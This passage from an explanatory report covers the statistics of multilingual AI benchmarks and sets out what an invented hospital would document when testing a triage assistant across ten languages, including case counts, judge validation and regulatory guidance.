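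Random orders would average about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven, so discrimination hardly carries over between languages. The difficulty of estimating discrimination is only part of the reason. When the researchers split the models into two halves and estimated discrimination in the same language with each half, the results correlated at about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 between languages. A tester who picks the most discriminating English questions for a shorter test therefore has little reason to expect them to discriminate well in Thai.

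The researchers then tested for differential functioning in difficulty. In each benchmark, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and compared the difficulty of the rest with English. On average, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the Global MMLU items differed by a statistically significant amount. For Global MMLU, the share ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. If a model had an even chance of answering a flagged item correctly, the difference shifted that chance by about 38 percentage points on average.

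These shares apply only to the items left after the most stable quarter became anchors. For MGSM, 48% of the 187 tested items is about 90, or 36% of all 250. The high figure for Swahili may also partly reflect guessing. If small models guess at most Swahili questions, easy and hard items will have similar scores, and a statistical model with no guessing floor can then show false changes in difficulty.

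Dhar and colleagues recommend treating science questions as more stable because their order of difficulty agreed better across languages. But when they searched for differential functioning, they flagged 45% of the items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the highest share of any subject area, compared with 24% in the humanities. Knowing an item's general subject therefore does not replace checking the item itself.

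### Choosing anchors from the same data

Dhar et al. and Zhang, Patel et al. both chose as anchors items that already seemed stable. In the safety study, the researchers excluded prompts that nearly all or almost none of the answers handled safely. They then measured how much each remaining prompt's difficulty and discrimination changed between English and the other languages, and kept the 40 that changed least. This is circular, because measuring those changes properly requires the common scale that the anchors are supposed to provide.

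Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked their choice of anchors with a method that instead compares models with similar total scores. The differences were smaller for the anchors than for the other candidates. But the method still flagged each anchor in three of the nine non-English languages on average, compared with 5.6 for the others, so the anchors are only relatively stable.

They also ran simulations in which they knew which prompts had gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, split evenly between the two directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors had one. When all the gaps made prompts harder, 60% did, which is worse than choosing at random. The method is therefore weakest when translation shifts most prompts the same way, which could happen if a translator consistently softened requests. With a more realistic mixture of gaps, 27% of the chosen anchors had one, but the researchers based that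 mixture on gaps they had estimated with the original anchors.

Wallin and Huang warn that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic when analysts choose anchors from the same data, because the intervals ignore the uncertainty in that choice. They recommend repeating the analysis with other anchors and assumptions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues similarly repeated their analysis with different reference languages. The model rankings stayed similar, but any two reference languages shared, on average, only about 55 of the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps. General conclusions about the models are therefore more reliable than a list of the prompts with the largest gaps.

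### Too few independent models

Educational testers may have thousands of students, but a language-model study usually has only tens or hundreds of models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking the same model again reduces noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. Related models can also share strengths and mistakes, which makes the standard errors misleading.

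The 1.9 million answers in the safety study came from only 16 models in five families. Estimates of general safety differed by an average of 0.04 between settings of the same model, compared with 0.47 between different models with similar failure rates. The 22 configurations that were least safe in English come from six models, four of them versions of Grok. Six models are enough to show that the reversal exists but too few to estimate how common it is. Most of the 16 were smaller, cheaper models, and none is among the strongest now available.

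### Flagged items that should stay

Differential functioning is a reason to examine an item, but Wallin and Huang caution that it does not make the item unfair. The right response depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a translation refers to medicine instead of illegal drugs, the tester should correct the prompt and run it again. The hexagon question is correctly translated, but it should not count in a comparison of English and German because it tests vocabulary only in English.

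Other flagged prompts may reveal a real weakness in the model that users need to know about. A model might refuse to write insults about an ethnic group in English but repeat them in Thai, where it has learned less about why they are offensive. The Thai prompt would then show a large gap because the model handles the subject badly in Thai. A statistical test cannot distinguish this from a translation fault, so someone who knows both languages and cultures has to read the prompt and the answers. If testers deleted every flagged prompt, they could remove evidence of harm along with the mistranslations, and the model's performance would look more similar across languages than it is.

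## What a safety-critical multilingual deployment should document

The final score doesn't show whether the tester deleted any prompts. Anyone who relies on the score therefore needs a record of how the tester produced it, especially if a wrong answer could injure someone.

Consider an invented hospital whose patients type their symptoms to an assistant in Arabic, Bengali, English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese, Polish, Somali, Spanish, Telugu or Vietnamese. The assistant tells each patient to go to the emergency department now, see a doctor the same day or book a routine appointment. Its most dangerous mistake is a missed emergency, in which someone who needs the emergency department gets one of the other two answers. The hospital keeps one page of its record for each language, and the Telugu page might look like this:

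| Item | Entry for Telugu |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Telugu script only; messages in Latin letters go to a nurse |
| Cases | 300 emergencies and 200 non-emergencies; two translators and a Telugu-speaking nurse; 14 cases adapted, 6 dropped (reasons attached) |
| Runs | Three wordings of each case, three runs of each wording |
| Missed emergencies | 0 of 300 (95% upper limit 1.0%) |
| False alarms | 31 of 200 (95% interval 11% to 21%) |
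| Scoring | Clinicians' answers for the triage category; an LLM judge for the advice, which caught 50 of 50 planted errors |
| Sources of variation in false alarms | Cases 70%, wordings 20%, repeats 10% |
| Untested languages | Fixed list of danger signs, then a nurse with an interpreter |
| Next test | After any change to the model, instructions or clinical guidelines, or after one missed emergency; otherwise in six months |

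### Languages, scripts and locations

The documentation should name the script of the test prompts as well as the language, because many Telugu and Hindi speakers type in Latin letters. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, sampled 3,153 WhatsApp messages from users of a maternal health service in India. Over 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised, so a test only in Telugu script would have covered about a quarter of the Telugu messages.

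The researchers had models label each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell. The table gives averages for the four best models across five Indian languages and Nepali.

| Correct label → model's label | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency → emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency → non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency → too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency → non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |

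The models did worse on romanised messages overall, mainly because they misjudged more non-emergencies. They dismissed fewer emergencies but called more of them too vague. How dangerous that is depends on what the product does next, since asking the patient for more detail is much safer than ending the chat. Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors among the service's 41 million users. That figure counts all errors equally and assumes one message per person.

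Real patients may write about different problems in different scripts, so the researchers also translated 453 health prompts into both scripts for each language. The romanised versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average, which suggests that the script itself causes part of the gap.

A model may also infer a patient's location from the language. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times in each of six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs but in none of the Japanese or Hindi ones, although its severity ratings were nearly the same in every language. Wong attributes this to the model guessing the patient's country and following that country's medical customs. In support of this, placing the English-speaking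 patient in Tokyo cut the rate from 30% to 6.7%.

Wong recommends stating the patient's location in the system instruction. The hospital should do this, but results may still differ between languages. When Wong's prompts placed every patient in the United States, the rate was 40% in English, 47% in Japanese and 97% in Chinese, so the spread between languages grew from 30 points to 57. These figures come from a single case, and no native speaker or clinician independently checked the prompts. Still, they are a good reason to record the stated location and include it in every test.

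### How many cases each language needs

For each test case, the record should include who wrote it, who checked the translation, what they changed and why the case suits the patients. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) point out that a health evaluation translated from English may leave out the questions Indian users have about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West.

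Suppose the hospital will accept a missed-emergency rate of up to 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance that n independent cases all pass is 0.99ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the hospital needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

If a hospital tests its assistant on about 300 emergency cases in one language and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in that language is below 1%. To make the same claim for each of ten languages, it needs about 3,000 results. The hospital can translate the same 300 cases into every language, because each set of results supports a claim about one language only. But the 3,000 results are not independent evidence about the assistant as a whole, since an assistant that fails a case in Hindi may also fail it in Bengali.

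Rewordings of a case don't count towards the 300 cases. Sixty cases in five wordings make 300 prompts, but a model that handles one description of a heart attack will probably handle the other four. If the hospital counts them as 60 cases, a perfect result shows only that the failure rate is below 4.9%. Extra wordings and repeated runs are useful for a stricter test, in which a case fails if any version of it fails in any run. With three wordings and three runs, 300 cases in ten languages require 9,000 prompts and 27,000 answers.

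Even a good assistant will often fail a test that allows no mistakes. If its true failure rate in Polish is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 cases. To raise that chance to about 80%, the hospital would need around 2,000 Polish cases and would allow up to 12 failures. It should record the planned number of cases before testing, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the 95% figure.

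The 95% also applies to each language separately. If the true rate were 1% in all ten languages and the results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one language passed.

### Results by language and type of harm

Suppose the assistant misses 0.5% of emergencies in nine languages and 8% in Somali. The average is

(9 × 0.5% + 8%)/10 = 1.25%

This looks like a slight overshoot of the 1% limit, but the rate for Somali speakers is eight times the limit. If the average is weighted by patients and Somali speakers have 2% of the emergencies, it falls to 0.65% and the assistant appears to pass. A test of 300 cases in the same proportions would include only six in Somali, and the assistant would have a 61% chance of passing all six.

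Results also need separating by the type of mistake. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, tested a maternal-health chatbot for India with 150 queries in each of three languages. In each language, 45 of the queries described an immediate emergency. The chatbot handled some of these wrongly:

| Response to an immediate emergency | English | Hindi | Assamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice to seek urgent care | 0 | 1 | 3 |
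| Advice to seek care the same day | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| **Total mistakes out of 45** | **5** | **7** | **6** |

The totals are nearly equal, although in the first row English has no failures and Assamese has the worst result. English's zero is weak evidence, because 45 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 6.4%. The main published figure is that the chatbot recognised 88.5% of cases needing care, which combines the three languages and two levels of urgency. It recognised 97% of immediate emergencies but only 80% of cases that needed care the same day.

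The hospital should also report false alarms, because an assistant that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency. The chatbot escalated 13.3% of the queries that needed no urgent care.

It also matters which part of the product the hospital tests. Of the chatbot's 263 escalations, 103 came from a triage step before it wrote an answer and 160 from a later check. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing the model and the finished product separately, so developers can tell where a failure arises.

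### Errors in the scoring

Software can compare the assistant's triage category with the clinicians' answer, so the hospital doesn't need an LLM judge for that part. It may need one for the accompanying advice, for instance to check that the assistant tells a patient with chest pain not to drive. The hospital should record which results depend on the judge and how the judge compared with human reviewers in each language.

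Judging urgency is particularly risky. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) found that people rated the urgency of crisis scenarios consistently across languages, but models' ratings of the same scenario varied widely, sometimes from "Not Urgent" to "Critical".

If a judge catches a share s of failures, a perfect score on 299 cases shows only that the true failure rate is below 1%/s. This limit rises from 1% for a judge that catches every failure to 1.25% for one that catches 80% and 2% for one that catches half.

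Measuring s, the share of unsafe answers the judge catches, is difficult because unsafe answers are rare. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 100 will contain about one, which is too few to test the judge. The hospital can instead write 50 unsafe answers in each language and mix them with ordinary ones. If the judge catches all 50 in a language, the hospital can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of similar unsafe answers in that language. The judge may still miss subtler problems that the test didn't include.

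### Consistent and erratic failures

Language is a fixed facet for this hospital, so the record should include a separate result for each of the ten languages instead of a variance component for language. Variance components are more useful within each language. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on testing, distinguishes systems that always fail on the same tasks from those that fail on different tasks each time, and only consistent failures allow a targeted fix.

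Suppose the hospital runs 300 cases ten times each in Spanish and Arabic, and both languages have a failure rate of 1%. In Spanish, the same three cases fail every time. In Arabic, 30 cases each fail once in ten runs. The total variance is the same in both languages, at 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, but it has different sources:

| | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 0.0099 (100%) | 0.0009 (9%) |
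| Differences between repeats | 0 | 0.0090 (91%) |

Clinicians can read the three Spanish cases and look for what they have in common. A single run in Arabic would reveal about three of the 30 unreliable cases, and the next run would reveal mostly different ones. If the hospital fixed only the first three, the other 27 would remain.

### Messages in untested languages

Some patients will write in a language the hospital does not list, such as Kurdish. The hospital should document how the software identifies the language, what it does with an unsupported one, and how often this works. A cautious design shows a fixed list of danger signs that clinicians have approved in many languages, then transfers the chat to a nurse with an interpreter.

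The language detector needs its own test, with romanised, misspelt and mixed-language messages. "Pet mein dard" is romanised Hindi for "stomach pain", but the detector might mistake it for English because of the first word. The message would then go to the assistant instead of a nurse.

Another option is to translate the message into a supported language. When Khullar and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert romanised messages to their native script, its triage score (a weighted F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) rose from 75.9 to 80.1. Translating them into English instead raised it to 78.9. But the translator would become part of the assistant, so the hospital would have to test the two together. Ticona and Anastasopoulos found that translations of crisis information were worst for low-resource languages, which are also those a hospital is least likely to have tested.

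### When to test again

The record describes one version of the assistant, so a change to the model, its instructions, the clinical guidelines, the translation software or the model provider should trigger a new test. Different providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

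A change to an assistant can raise its overall score while making it miss more emergencies, so the overall score alone can't show whether the change is safe. Khullar and colleagues tried a prompt that made GPT-4o convert messages to their native script and reason before answering. On romanised messages, its overall score rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When they used the new prompt only for messages that GPT-4o had first called too vague, the overall score rose to 82.5 and the share of emergencies caught to 69.3%.

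After its engineers fix a failure, the hospital also needs new cases, because the fix may only have taught the assistant to handle the original 300. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the final test items separate from those used to adjust the system. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a leaked English test can compromise its translations, so testers should protect their items and replace them regularly.

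Monitoring real patients is necessary but can't replace testing before launch. With ten Somali emergencies a month and a failure rate of 8%, the assistant would miss two or three in the first three months. The hospital would learn of them only if someone connected the patient's later illness with the chat. One confirmed miss should therefore be enough to suspend triage advice in Somali until the hospital has retested it.

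### What official and industry documents ask for

Much of the recent guidance on AI testing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief is the most specific about language. It recommends that testers report results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, testing method and disagreement between raters, rather than rely on a single overall score. It also recommends that they validate LLM judges in each language. But the brief covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so a hospital could apply it only by analogy.

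The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to report uncertainty, check automated scoring against human judgments, keep full logs and consider worst-case results when assessing risk. It begins by noting that people develop and use AI across languages, but it gives no instructions for testing by language. Its advice that tests should resemble real use arguably implies this, but a tester could easily miss it. The guide also excludes tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

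The US agency NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a test covered. Presenting an overall score as proof of safety in Somali would be such a claim.

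The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026. Bhatia and colleagues call the commitments a clear but nonbinding requirement to test models in multiple languages. The wording quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* is weaker, since it describes organisations and governments collaborating on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages. These could help the hospital build its Somali test, but the quoted wording doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

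Binding duties are more likely to come from laws on medical devices and high-risk AI. The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk and requires their providers to describe, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for particular groups of people. Those groups could include speakers of a particular language, although the provision doesn't mention language. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to supply instructions in the languages each member state chooses, but translated instructions are not evidence that the assistant works in those languages.

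### From test results to a safety argument

A safety argument connects a specific claim, such as "the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies described in Somali", to the evidence for it. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how far an LLM judge can provide such evidence. In its demonstration, one AI agent plays an anaesthetist and summarises a patient's risks before surgery. Other agents play specialists and write their own summaries. A judge then compares the summaries and scores the anaesthetist agent out of 100.

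Coverage of the risks and inclusion of critical items each make up 30% of the score. Correctness makes up 20%, and the order of priorities and the recommended actions make up 10% each. Missing one critical item limits that part to 0.40 of its full value. If the other parts were perfect, the score would still be

100 × (0.30 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 82

which counts as medium agreement. To stop good marks elsewhere from hiding a dangerous omission, a further rule caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person. The hospital needs a similar rule for languages, so that an 8% failure rate in Somali blocks triage advice in Somali whatever the average.

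The cap works only if a specialist agent flags the omission. The high oxygen levels used in anaesthesia can cause fatal lung damage in a patient who once took the chemotherapy drug bleomycin. If the anaesthetist agent and the specialist agents all miss the drug, the judge will find that they agree and may give a high score. The hospital faces the same risk if its assistant and its judge both misinterpret a Somali expression for chest pain. An answer that clinicians wrote in advance doesn't depend on how either model interprets the expression.

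Clegg and colleagues also doubt that anyone can show that a judge will recognise every way of writing a medical finding, such as "SpO₂" for arterial oxygen saturation. Ten languages would add many more variants to check. They report no error rates and did not study other languages, so their work shows what evidence a hospital should demand but not how well judges perform. They note that a working version of their system would count as a medical device and need a full safety audit.

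### Full testing, tiers or fewer languages

Testing all ten languages fully takes at least 3,000 emergency prompts, along with translators and clinicians for each language. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into tiers because no tester can cover the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth. High-priority languages would get full capability, others would get basic capability, and low-resource languages would get a safety floor and targeted research. Priority would depend on factors such as the number of speakers, the variety of scripts and the resources available.

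Suppose the hospital tests its four largest languages with 300 emergency cases each and the other six with 100 each. It then needs 1,800 prompts, 40% fewer than the 3,000 in a full test. But 100 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3%. With 200 emergencies a year in Somali, the hospital could still miss almost six, compared with two after a full test. It would therefore have the weakest evidence for the smaller languages, even though models are often less accurate in languages with little training text.

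If the hospital supports only the four largest languages, the assistant can't give bad advice in the other six, but people who speak those languages still need care. Some will wait for an interpreter, some will write in limited English that the English test didn't cover, and some will give up. Before it decides, the hospital needs to measure how often the service these patients would otherwise get mishandles emergencies, and compare the assistant with it. If the telephone line mishandles 5% of Somali speakers' emergencies, an assistant that misses fewer than 3% could prevent harm despite failing the 1% limit, but if the line mishandles only 0.5%, the same assistant could cause harm.

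A sensible compromise is to keep the same safety limit for every language but vary what the assistant does. It would give triage advice only in languages that had passed the full test. In the others, it could answer questions about opening hours or parking and send anyone who mentioned symptoms to a nurse. The hospital would have to pay for interpreters and check that messages about symptoms reached the nurse, including when a patient mentions chest pain while asking about parking. Recognising a symptom should be easier than judging its urgency, but the hospital would again need about 300 cases per language to show that fewer than 1% of these messages fail to reach the nurse. The main saving would be in clinical review, because reviewers would not have to agree on a triage category for each case. The hospital could then run the next full test in the language whose speakers wait longest for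 a nurse, even if other languages have more speakers.
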